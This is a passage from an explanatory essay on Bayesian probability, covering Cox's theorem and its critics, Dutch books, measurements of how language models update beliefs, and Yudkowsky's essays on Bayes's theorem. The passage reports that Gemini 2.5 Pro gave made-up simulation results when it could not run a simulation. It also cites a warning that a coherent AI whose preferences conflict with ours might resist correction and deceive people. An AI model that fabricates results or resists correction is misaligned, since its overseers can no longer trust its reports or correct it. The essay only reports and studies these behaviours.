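Yudkowsky recalls someone telling him that orthodox statisticians rule out the impossible families and count the rest, because nobody can know q. But that count amounts to setting q at 1. Setting it at 1/2 is also an assumption, though a milder one than it looks, because the answer depends only on the average of the values you consider possible, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Someone with no reason to think that parents prefer to mention sons or daughters will have an average of 1/2. Jaynes's version of the law requires a single number, so it doesn't allow a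 more cautious person to say only that the answer lies between 1/3 and 1, even though that seems reasonable.

We don't always need to know how someone came by the evidence. Jaynes (1990) gave an example in *Probability Theory as Logic*. Two medical researchers test the same treatment. One planned to stop after 100 patients. The other, who had staked his reputation on the treatment, planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Both end up with 100 patients and 70 cures. Orthodox statisticians would analyse these results differently, because the second researcher could have produced different data from the first. Jaynes thought this absurd. Whatever the true cure rate, this particular run of cures and failures is equally probable under either plan, since the decision to stop depended only on results that we can also see. By contrast, the mathematician chose her words by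 looking at her family, which we can't see, so her way of choosing affects what we should conclude.

The orthodox view has a practical basis, since a researcher who checks after every patient and stops at the first "significant" result will get many false positives. Jaynes replied that no honest researcher has any real chance of producing strong evidence for an appreciably false conclusion this way. His reply is more reassuring about large errors than about small ones.

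### The robot and the theorem

Jaynes wanted to show that these rules are more than one school's preference. In his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), he imagines a robot that reasons about statements, each of them either true or false. He doesn't begin by giving it probabilities. He begins with what we would want from its reasoning:

- The robot uses a real number to represent how plausible a statement is.
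- Its reasoning agrees with common sense in direction. If A becomes more plausible, and B is as plausible given A as it was before, then "A and B" must not become less plausible.
- It is consistent. When it can reach a conclusion by several routes, they must all lead to the same number. It also uses all the relevant evidence it has, and it treats equivalent states of knowledge alike.

The step from these requirements to probability comes from a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. In outline, it goes like this:

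1. The plausibility of "A and B" should depend only on how plausible A is and how plausible B is once we grant A. Call these numbers x and y, and let F(x, y) be the rule that combines them.
2. With three statements, the robot can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Consistency requires F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).
3. If F is smooth enough and increases with each of its inputs, the only solutions are multiplication, or multiplication after relabelling the numbers. On the new scale, p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | A and C). This is the product rule.
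4. The plausibility of "not A" should depend only on the plausibility of A, and denying a statement twice should return the original number. Together with the product rule, and after one more relabelling, this gives p(A | C) + p(not A | C) = 1.
5. "A or B" is false only when both are false. Applying steps 3 and 4 to that case gives the sum rule, p(A or B | C) = p(A | C) + p(B | C) − p(A and B | C).

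Bayes's theorem follows from the product rule because "A and B" is the same statement as "B and A". Someone who thinks in odds instead of percentages follows the same rules on a different scale.

Jaynes thought AI researchers of the 1980s showed what happens without these rules. Some of their programs attached a "confidence factor" to each statement, and one program, GURU, let its user choose among seven ways of combining two such factors. A popular method was to average them. Suppose three statements have confidences of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives the combined statement a confidence of 0.4, but starting with the last two gives the same statement a confidence of 0.55.

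Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had reached the same rules earlier, by thinking about bets. They treated a degree of belief as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the belief is true. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), exactly one of two events must happen, and someone believes in the first to degree 0.6 and in the second to degree 0.5. She should be willing to buy both tickets for $1.10, but she will get back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a "Dutch book", and one can be made against someone exactly when her beliefs break the axioms of probability.

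The example shows that the person's two prices can't both be fair, even though she could sensibly refuse to bet, especially with a stranger who wants to buy and sell several tickets at once. But it covers only the beliefs she holds at one time. Showing that she should follow Bayes's theorem when she changes her mind takes a longer argument, with some bets made before the evidence arrives and some after.

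### How much this proves

Jaynes claimed in *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* that only one set of rules is both consistent and in line with common sense. In 1994 the mathematician Jeff Paris pointed out problems with Cox's proof and gave a rigorous one, using an extra assumption that no finite world can meet. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern then showed that the theorem can fail without that assumption. His *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) describes a system of beliefs about a world with only twelve possible states. The system meets the assumptions in steps 1 and 4, with an F that is smooth and increasing, yet no relabelling can turn it into probability.

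Halpern started with ordinary probabilities and changed a few of them by a tiny amount, δ. Multiplying 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives 3/19 however you group them. In his system, one grouping gives 3/19 and the other gives (3 − δ)/19. The reasoner never runs into this contradiction, because the three numbers come up only in pairs, in different parts of the small world, and never together in a single chain of statements. Cox's proof requires step 2 to hold for all numbers, but in a finite world consistency forces it to hold in only finitely many cases.

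Another of Halpern's examples, from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, is a simpler rule that sets the plausibility of "A and B" to the smaller of the two numbers. The smallest of three numbers is the same however they are grouped, so this rule passes step 2, and only the demand for smoothness or strict increase excludes it. Jaynes overstated the case when he said that any rule not equivalent to multiplication would produce inconsistencies with more than two statements. A better objection to this rule is that it wastes information. If A has a plausibility of 0.2, the result is 0.2 whether B has 0.3 or 0.9.

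Paul Snow replied that Cox had seen the gap and had explicitly assumed that step 2 holds for all numbers. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, conceded the point but thought it made the theorem less attractive, because the assumptions now contained so much of the conclusion. He listed several ways to rescue the theorem. One is to suppose that the reasoner can always think about extra, irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, until there are enough statements to fill the gaps. Another is to require the same F for every world the reasoner might consider. Halpern doubted that either was natural, because many AI applications concern a fixed, finite set of possibilities. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, observe that Paris's proof doesn't apply even to a pair of dice. They instead propose an axiom that the system must still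 work when one considers the same event happening again.

These repairs are easy to accept for a reasoner that might have to think about anything. A mind that can consider twelve states of the world can also consider a coin toss, and needing different rules for each would be strange. The requirement that plausibility be a single real number is harder to defend. As Halpern points out, it makes any two beliefs comparable, so a reasoner must judge a recession next year to be more likely than life on Europa, less likely, or equally likely. The cautious person who answered "between 1/3 and 1" has broken this requirement, and Cox's theorem gives her no reason to accept it.

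Choosing a prior is a bigger problem in practice. Someone who is 99% sure that the Earth is flat can satisfy Cox's conditions and avoid every Dutch book. Jaynes went further and held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He championed the principle of maximum entropy, which American Scientist explains as choosing, from all the probability distributions that agree with what you know, the one that leaves you most uncertain. If you know only that a die has six faces, this gives each face a probability of 1/6.

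The method depends on having a list of possibilities. If the list for the first self-improving AI is just "safe" and "unsafe", each gets 1/2. But if you list ten kinds of AI and only one of them is safe, safety gets 1/10. There is no agreed list. Yudkowsky later favoured Solomonoff induction, which gives a higher prior to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. This is more principled, but no computer can calculate these priors exactly.

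Even with a prior, the calculation soon becomes impossible. Thirty yes-or-no statements can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, and a complete set of beliefs has a probability for each. A perfectly consistent reasoner must also give every contradiction zero probability, so it would have to recognise them all, including those that would take a mathematician years to uncover. No brain or computer can do this. In 2006, Loosemore doubted that probability was the right way to understand cognition at all.

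Yudkowsky replied that even an unavoidable compromise can make an answer less accurate. If a machine can't complete the exact calculation and uses a shortcut, its error is still measured against the exact answer. This seems right, but it gives an engineer little help in choosing among shortcuts, since a crude rule that finishes in a second may get closer to the right answer than a Bayesian calculation that runs out of time. Goertzel could therefore agree with Yudkowsky in 2002 that probability theory describes good reasoning in principle and still find the description of limited use.

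### "I don't see why this would fail"

Yudkowsky wanted to be able to defend a design for Friendly AI the way Jaynes defended a calculation, an ambition that goes well beyond anything in the theorem. A designer would have to show that a method was right, and could no longer just say that they didn't see why it would fail.

The odds form of Bayes's theorem shows why that remark is such weak support. Suppose that one design in a hundred is safe, and that the designer would spot the flaw in an unsafe design 10% of the time. The designer is then certain to find no flaw in a safe design and 90% likely to find none in an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, so finding no flaw raises the probability of safety from 1% to about 1.1%. If the designer would spot 99% of flaws, the ratio is 100 and the probability rises to about 50%. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the designer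 is at finding flaws, and nobody had a record of finding them in machines more intelligent than people.

Jaynes's proof supports Yudkowsky's warning. Jaynes and several others before him accepted step 2, but Paris found that it needed a further assumption, and Halpern's small counterexample showed that the theorem can fail without one. The example is also discouraging, because this was a short proof about a subject that mathematicians had studied since 1654, and it started from requirements that most people find easy to accept. A proof about Friendly AI would presumably be far longer, and people had not agreed on what it should prove. Yudkowsky also wanted to see that a design choice was the only possible one, which is more than safety requires, since engineers can show that a bridge will stand without showing that no other bridge would.

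### Networks that nobody derived

In 1990 Jaynes predicted that AI would "continue to stumble about" until its researchers recognised that abandoning Bayesian probability had been a disastrous error. Peter Cheeseman had published an eight-page article in 1988 urging AI researchers to use Bayesian methods, and 26 authors had responded with 62 pages of criticism. One objected that these methods don't tell anyone how to come up with hypotheses. Jaynes answered that no other method does either, and that it is up to us to specify the problem. This is a good answer for a statistician, but an AI that is supposed to think for itself needs a way to generate hypotheses.

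The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of data. Nobody derived their designs from Cox's theorem or showed beforehand that they would reason correctly. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) describes the investment in them as a bet that learning patterns in language on a large enough scale could by itself produce superhuman AI, but he argues for combining language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of thought.

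Training does involve probability, though. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the piece that came next. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, if a word follows some phrase 70% of the time, the model does best on average by giving it a probability of exactly 70%. The 2026 review *Everything Is Prediction* interprets language modelling as a learned form of Bayesian prediction. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* similarly explains that a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt because training pushes it towards the ideal predictor for a mixture of tasks, which is the one that adapts fastest on average. So a network might come to approximate The Rules even though no designer put them there. Researchers have to measure after training how closely it does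 so.

One test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. The average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of holding each, must equal their belief today. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts experiments from 2024 in which language models violated this condition on simple artificial data. The models' predictions also depend on the order of the examples in a prompt, even where order should make no difference.

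In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models shift their probabilities when given evidence. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They measured the probability a model gave each author before and after the evidence, and the probability it gave the evidence assuming each author was the favourite. They then compared the actual change in the odds with the change that Bayes's theorem requires. Across 6,460 such comparisons, the actual and required changes were more closely correlated in larger models. But every model changed its odds too little, and the models in the main table moved less than half as far as they should have, which Imran and colleagues could not fully explain. They tested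 only models with up to about 14 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction, so their results are weak evidence about the systems people use in 2026.

Training can bring a model closer to the standard. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had models infer a user's preferences from earlier choices and recommend flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that without special training, models often relied on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Qiu and colleagues trained one model on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistaken early guesses, and another on the flights users actually chose.

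In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The first model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, where chance would give 33%, though this comparison favours the first because it had learned to copy the assistant. From the middle layers of both networks, the researchers could decode something close to the assistant's beliefs about what the user wanted, more accurately in the first. Transplanting those beliefs from the first model into the second improved the second's recommendations, though not to the level of the first. So the first model did more than imitate the assistant's answers, since it represented something like the right beliefs and partly used them to make recommendations.

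Filbry and colleagues tested newer models, also in October 2026. They first asked for probabilities of future events and looked for Dutch books. When they put related questions in separate conversations, most of the models gave incompatible answers in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of thirty. These models can keep their probabilities consistent when the questions appear together, but they don't carry a single set of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

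Filbry and colleagues then gave models an invented science with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt supplied the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian who chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic.

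A harder version of the task had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this without prompting, along with the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. Yudkowsky had this kind of approximation in mind, one that aims at the exact answer. However, the experimenters had supplied the hypotheses and the prior, and coming up with those is the hardest part.

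None of this bears on what an AI would do with accurate beliefs. Imran and colleagues warn that a model that updates its beliefs well and has coherent preferences may behave like an agent that maximises expected utility. If its preferences conflicted with ours, it might resist correction and deceive people to avoid it. Jaynes's robot has no preferences, so his requirements can't rule out such behaviour.

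## What did the essays on Bayes's theorem teach?

Someone who accepts probability theory as a law still has to learn how to follow it. Yudkowsky wrote four essays in the 2000s to help with this. The first, from 2003, teaches Bayes's theorem, and a sequel from 2005 uses it to examine what makes a good explanation. The other two, a fable about truth and a list of virtues, contain almost no mathematics.

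### The mammography problem

Yudkowsky begins *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* with a problem about breast cancer screening. At age forty, 1% of women who come for routine screening have the disease. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. If a woman in this group has a positive mammogram, how likely is she to have cancer?

In percentages, we first need the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and then the share who are healthy and test positive:

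- Cancer and positive: 1% × 80% = 0.8%
- Healthy and positive: 99% × 9.6% = 9.5%

Together, 10.3% of women test positive. The woman's chance of having cancer is 0.8% divided by 10.3%, or about 7.8%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 women. Of these, 100 have cancer, and 80 of the 100 test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 healthy women also test positive. So 80 of the roughly 1,030 women with positive mammograms have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

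In odds form, the prior odds of cancer are 1:99. The likelihood ratio is 80% to 9.6%, or 25:3. Multiplying the two gives 25:297, which is 25 chances in 322, or 7.8%.

Yudkowsky reports that only about 15% of doctors get this right and that most answer between 70% and 80%. They seem to give the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, instead of the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. He compares them to second-graders who are told that eighteen people got on a bus and then seven more, are asked how old the driver is, and answer "twenty-five." If only one woman in a million had breast cancer, almost every positive result would be a false alarm, but someone who ignores the base rate would still answer 80%.

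He also varies the test's false positive rate while still having it detect 80% of cancers. If only one healthy woman in a million got a false positive, a positive result would mean a 99.988% chance of cancer. If 80% of healthy women got one, the chance after a positive result would stay at 1%, and the test would be no more informative than a light that flashes at random.

Most readers see the formula only near the end. Yudkowsky had tried starting with it and found that people lost track of which probability went where.

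### Why counts help

The use of counts comes from Gigerenzer and his fellow psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage. In 1995 they gave students a set of problems like this one, and the students got 16% right with percentages and 46% right with counts. Yudkowsky gives 46% as the figure for doctors, and Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found the same figure in a later study of doctors.

The counts have to be what Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call natural frequencies, which come from repeatedly dividing a single group of people. For example, of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. Yudkowsky also includes a version in which 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, 800 of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of 1,000 women without cancer test positive. These are also whole numbers, but the 800 and the 96 come from separate groups of 1,000, so you have to account for the base rate before comparing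 them. With natural frequencies, the 80 women with cancer and the 950 without it who test positive already reflect the base rate.

Psychologists disagree about why this works. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews the field and describes two main explanations. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to handle events as people meet them, one at a time, and compared percentages to Roman numerals typed into a calculator built for Arabic ones. Others think that counts help only because they make it obvious which group is part of which. An experiment in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) partly supports both explanations. With percentages in plain text, 6% of answers were correct. A branching diagram of the same percentages raised this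 to 22%, so showing the structure helps even without counts. Counts produced more correct answers, 42% in plain text and 60% in a diagram.

The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis that Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published in 2017. On average, 4% of people solved the problems when the numbers were given as probabilities, and 24% did when they were given as natural frequencies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier report on the project, covered 90 effects from 30 papers. The advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both versions of a problem came with pictures.

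Even when a problem is stated in counts, about three people in four get the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that many of them converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem hard again. They may have learned in school that probability problems require this.

Results vary widely with the people and the problem. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015) averaged 7% correct with probabilities and 45% with counts over four tasks. On the simplest task, they got 1% correct with probabilities and 59% with counts. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), hardly anyone understood prenatal test results given as percentages, but almost 30% understood them as counts. The effect sizes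 (phi) were between 0.37 and 0.41, on a scale where 0 means that the format made no difference and 1 means that it decided every answer. People rated the information about equally useful in either format, so those given percentages were largely unaware of how much they had failed to understand.

Training can help more than rewording the problem. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant. After they learned to turn the probabilities into counts, 87% could. Yudkowsky had warned that people rapidly forget Bayesian methods once the lessons end, but this may depend on how the methods are taught. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2023 review, includes an experiment in which students who had practised with trees of counts were almost three times as accurate two months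 later as students who had learned the formula. Fenwick and colleagues add that people can also learn to solve the problems in percentages and retain the skill, so counts are probably best seen as a good starting point for beginners.

This is encouraging for Yudkowsky's method, though none of these researchers tested his essay. A copy was among the documents for a University of Colorado course in spring 2021. Yudkowsky has since added a note at the top, in which he calls the essay obsolete and refers readers to a newer guide.

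### From one test to many opinions

Counts become clumsy when there are several tests. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) calls natural frequencies the gold standard for explaining a single test result, but suggests that they may be less suitable for a sequence. The odds form is easier to use for a sequence because each independent test only adds another multiplication. Yudkowsky invents a second test with a likelihood ratio of 18:1 and a third with 7:2. A woman who tests positive on all three has odds of (1 × 25 × 18 × 7) to (99 × 3 × 1 × 2), or 3,150 to 594, a probability of 84%.

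Following Jaynes, he then takes logarithms, so that the reader can add instead of multiply. Ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds gives their value in decibels, the unit engineers use for loudness. The woman's odds start at −20 decibels. The tests add 9, 13 and 5, which brings the odds to 7 decibels, or about 5 to 1. The order in which the tests are added doesn't change the result.

The doctors gave one test far too much weight, but people give evidence too little weight in a problem with poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. You pick a bag at random, draw twelve chips, putting each one back, and get eight reds and four blues. In 1966 Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards found that most people are then 70% to 80% sure that they have the mostly red bag. Each red chip favours that bag by 7 to 3 and each blue chip cancels one red,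 so the four extra reds give odds of about 30 to 1, or 97%. A general instruction to trust evidence less, or more, would therefore have helped one group and hurt the other.

Near the end, Yudkowsky describes asking people in an internet chat room whether they expected a nuclear war in the next twenty years. One said no, but thought that biological warfare would wipe out 99.4% of humanity within ten years. Yudkowsky asked why it couldn't be 100%. "Because I'm an optimist," the man answered. He would be just as likely to be an optimist whether or not the weapons were going to kill everyone, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his optimism is not evidence either way.

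This is a fair use of the theorem, and it gives a precise reason for rejecting a bad argument, but it doesn't supply a better estimate. The mammography problem came with a base rate and two error rates that researchers had measured, while the people in the chat room had none of these figures for human extinction by biological weapons.

### A fixed amount of clay

The sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (Yudkowsky, 2005), is about what it means to explain something. Yudkowsky tells a story about physics students who touch a metal plate beside a hot radiator and find that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. Some suggest air currents, others strange patterns in the metal. In fact, their teacher turned the plate around before they came in. Yudkowsky thinks the students failed because none of them wrote that the result seemed impossible. Their theories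 sounded like physics, but the students would have used the same words if the near side had been warm.

To make this exact, he compares probability to a lump of clay that a theory must divide among all the possible results. The total is always 1, so putting more on one result means taking some from another. He then looks for a fair way to score a prediction once the result is known.

An obvious score is the probability that you gave to the actual result, but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose a light flashes red half the time, blue 30% of the time and green 20%. If you state those probabilities honestly, your average score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If you claim to be certain of red every time, your average is 0.5. Yudkowsky wants a score that you can maximise only by stating what you really expect. He also wants the total to be the same whether we count two flashes as two predictions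 or as one. If you give green a probability of 60%, and then blue 25% after green, you have given "green, then blue" a probability of 15%. So the score for 0.15 must equal the score for 0.6 plus the score for 0.25. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition in just this way, and apart from the choice of base, he concludes that only the logarithm will do:

Score = log(probability given to the actual result)

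With base-2 logarithms, the scores are in bits. They are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, and the best possible score is zero.

For an experiment with four possible results, a sharp theory might assign a probability of 0.85 to one result and 0.05 to each of the others, while a vague theory might assign 0.25 to each of the four.

| | The result the sharp theory favours | Any one of the other three |
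|---|---|---|
| Probability under the sharp theory | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Probability under the vague theory | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Score of the sharp theory, in bits | −0.23 | −4.32 |
| Score of the vague theory, in bits | −2 | −2 |
| Likelihood ratio, sharp to vague | 3.4 to 1 | 1 to 5 |

The evidence favours the sharp theory by 3.4 to 1 if the favoured result occurs, and the vague theory by 5 to 1 if any other does. Starting from even odds, the sharp theory's probability would rise to 77% or fall to 17%. Because the vague theory fits every result, it can never gain much. The sharp theory predicts the favoured result 85% of the time, but over many trials it beats the vague theory as long as that result occurs more than about 57% of the time.

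This works only if someone states the theory before seeing the result. There are four such sharp theories, one for each possible result, so one of them will have given a probability of 0.85 to whatever happens. Suppose we start by giving the vague theory a probability of one half and each sharp theory one eighth. After one result, the four sharp theories together still have exactly half. We now know which of them to favour, but we have no more reason than before to think that any of them is right. If the same result comes up again, the odds move to about 2.9 to 1 in favour of a sharp theory. Yudkowsky makes this point with a coin. Any sequence of ten flips fits the hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to produce exactly that sequence, but this is no reason to suspect the coin until the sequence repeats.

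The score also gives a reason to reject the idea that being rational means being modest. You can be perfectly calibrated, meaning your stated confidence matches how often you are right, by answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question. Over ten questions, this gives the correct set of answers a probability of 1 in 1,024. Someone who says "90%" each time and is wrong twice is less well calibrated, but scores higher because they gave the correct set a probability of about 4 in 1,000.

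### Explanations that fit everything

Yudkowsky first criticizes arguments that reach the same conclusion whatever the evidence. His example is from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women accused of witchcraft and wrote about their trials in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof of guilt, but so did a good one, since witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison were also taken as proof. Under Bayes's theorem, if fear makes guilt more probable, calm must make it less probable.

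Yudkowsky finds a milder form of the error in the history of science. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which escaped from things as they burned. By his account, they attributed results to phlogiston only after observing them, so their theory was "a disguised hypothesis of zero knowledge". This is harsh on the chemists, because the theory did lead to a successful prediction. In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley suspected that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, heating a metal's ash in the gas should turn the ash back into metal, and it did. Yudkowsky's other example, the vital force that was supposed to distinguish living matter from dead, fits his description better.

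He then applies the test to claims about minds. He has very often heard that intelligence is an "emergent phenomenon", meaning that it arises from many simple parts interacting. He accepts models of how an ant colony's behaviour emerges from the behaviour of ants. But used alone, the word fits anything an intelligent system might do, so learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't let anyone make new predictions. He suggests deleting "emergent" from such sentences, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether they have lost any information. He similarly objects to treating consciousness as a mystery beyond science, because he thinks mystery is a property of questions, not answers.

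Yudkowsky also criticized some AI researchers for praising randomness. When adding noise to a program made it work better, they credited the creative power of chaos. He argued that if random noise reliably improves a program, some part of the program must have been doing worse than chance.

The complaint about emergence has held up better than the one about noise. Engineers now have neural networks with abilities that nobody designed piece by piece, and calling those abilities emergent still doesn't help anyone predict the next one. But they built the networks without the detailed model of intelligence that Yudkowsky found missing, and they found noise very useful. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported that switching off randomly chosen units during training makes a network better at handling examples it hasn't seen. A cleverer method might do the same job without randomness, but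 that wouldn't mean the original program was worse than chance.

The test is hard to apply to a claim like "intelligence is emergent", which has no numbers in it, unlike the four-outcome example. Yudkowsky admits that some hypotheses are so vague that only a superhuman intelligence could work out exactly how vague they are. His claim that emergence amounts to zero knowledge is therefore an informal estimate of its score, and someone who likes the idea could estimate it differently.

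Yudkowsky also calls his own standard too strict. Darwin's theory of natural selection made no numerical predictions at first, and it mostly explained known facts. It also conflicted with the best physics of the time, since Lord Kelvin had calculated that the Sun could not have burned for long enough. But Darwin was right, and Kelvin's calculation failed because he didn't know about nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky calls such theories "semitechnical". Someone who makes many rough predictions and is right 80% of the time can still build up an enormous lead over someone who is only guessing. He adds that demanding predictions in advance is a custom that keeps scientists honest, and that no theorem requires it. These concessions make the essay more reasonable, but they leave the reader without a simple rule for telling a new theory like Darwin's from a mistaken one like phlogiston.

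### Conspirators, a shepherd and twelve virtues

The essays are full of jokes, many about belonging to a sect. The 2003 essay has boxes of "fun facts" about the Bayesian Conspiracy, a shadowy group of scientists who control publication, tenure and "the illicit traffic in grad students". Nine silent figures at the top make up the Bayes Council, and anyone who finishes the essay becomes an initiate. The 2005 essay describes a religion called Bayesianity, in which the mathematician Laplace meets you after death and multiplies together the probabilities you gave to everything that ever happened to you. The only mortal sin is to give zero probability to something that then happens, because that makes the whole product zero.

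The joke about Laplace teaches some mathematics with an example involving AI. Yudkowsky asks how sure you should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow. If you think there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence built in someone's basement will take the Sun apart within ten years, you should be about 99.98% sure of tomorrow's sunrise. You gain nothing by rounding this up to sound confident or down to sound humble.

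"The Simple Truth" is about what makes a belief true. Yudkowsky's website dates it 2008, but it is probably older, because the 2003 essay, last updated in June 2006, includes it in its reading list. A shepherd drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. When the bucket is empty, he can go to bed. His apprentice and a visiting official called Mark argue about where the bucket gets its magic. Mark says that every bucket has its own truth and that people create their own realities. At the end he steps off a cliff to prove it. The shepherd thinks the bucket works because passing sheep cause pebbles to go in, and that it works whether or not anyone believes in it. He calls whatever determines the results of his experiments "reality", since those results sometimes surprise him.

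The story fills a gap in the mathematical essays, which assume that probabilities are about some fact. Readers on LessWrong later disagreed over whether it explains truth or only how a brain comes to hold useful beliefs. The pebbles are easier to understand than a truth of mathematics or morality, where it is less obvious what corresponds to the sheep. In *Glide Meditation #1*, another reader complains that the shepherd seems to lack the empathy he would need to answer questions well. Mark is a fool from the start, so the story is unlikely to persuade anyone who holds a careful version of his view.

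"Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006) turns the mathematics into advice about character. The first two virtues are curiosity and relinquishment, which is the willingness to give up a belief, and the last two are scholarship and a nameless virtue that Yudkowsky also calls the void. Under precision, he writes that each piece of evidence should shift a belief by exactly the right amount, and that even people who can't do the mathematics benefit from knowing that it exists, because it leaves no room for their whims. Under simplicity, he warns that each added detail is another chance to be wrong. Evenness is perhaps the most useful virtue. Yudkowsky warns that if you look for flaws only in arguments you dislike, every flaw you learn to detect makes you "that much stupider". The last virtue draws on the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who wrote that a fighter must think of cutting the enemy with every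 movement. Yudkowsky writes that every step of reasoning must likewise cut through to the right answer, and that following the proper method is no excuse for missing it.

All four essays later appeared as interludes in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 1,750-page collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Because of its length, a reader, Michael (2018), summarized each part in a few pages in *Rationality: Abridged*. Massimo Gauthier turned the fable into a play for the Secular Solstice (Yudkowsky and Gauthier, *The Simple Truth*).

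### Too much work for one theorem?

In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that Bayes's theorem sets the limit on what anyone can learn from a piece of evidence, as thermodynamics limits the work an engine can do. He still treated "Bayesian" as another word for "rational", and he now called science a special case of the theorem.

Gigerenzer, whose research had given the essay its best teaching method, rejected this view of rationality. In *Smart Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (2003) describes giving a similar mammography problem to radiologists with decades of experience. Their answers ranged from 1% to 90%, and he showed them how to use counts. But he also argued that omniscience and optimisation are the wrong ideals for human reason, since nobody knows the optimal solution to most important problems. For example, a player catches a high ball without calculating its path, by watching it and adjusting his speed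 so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This gets him to the right place even though he ignores almost all the information.

The 2005 essay contains what amounts to a reply. Engineers don't model an airliner atom by atom, and a simplified model that slightly violates conservation of momentum might even give them the best forecast they can compute, though the airliner itself still obeys that law. Likewise, the player's shortcut doesn't conflict with probability theory. But Gigerenzer would teach people which shortcut suits which situation, while Yudkowsky wanted them to understand probability theory first, and most people can't apply it without numbers.

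The claim about science runs into a similar problem. Yudkowsky treats Popper's view, that evidence can only refute, as a rough version of the theorem. If a theory gives a result one chance in a million, and its rivals give it one in a hundred, the result shifts the odds against the theory by a factor of 10,000. A successful prediction is rarely so decisive, because some rival may have predicted the same thing. This is a good account of why refutation is usually stronger. But to calculate how far a success confirms a theory, we need the probability of the result if the theory is false, and that depends on every possible alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky himself says we can't go through them all. A Bayesian can still compare two known theories, as in the example with four outcomes, but this only shows which one the evidence favors, and both could be wrong.

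In one of the fun facts, Yudkowsky jokes that the answer to where priors originally come from is "Never ask that question." In the serious text that follows, he says that priors are true or false and that we can check them against reality. If you think 920 women in 10,000 have breast cancer and the real number is 100, your prior is wrong. We can check that prior by counting actual women, but we have no such count for the first self-improving AI.

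The 2005 essay offers the better answer of judging the person instead of the single number. If someone says "90%" about many things and is right nine times in ten, we have some reason to trust their next 90%. This would help with AI only if the person had a record of predictions on similar questions, and in 2005 hardly any such questions had been settled.

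## What did the 2006 chapter say about bias and judgments of catastrophe?

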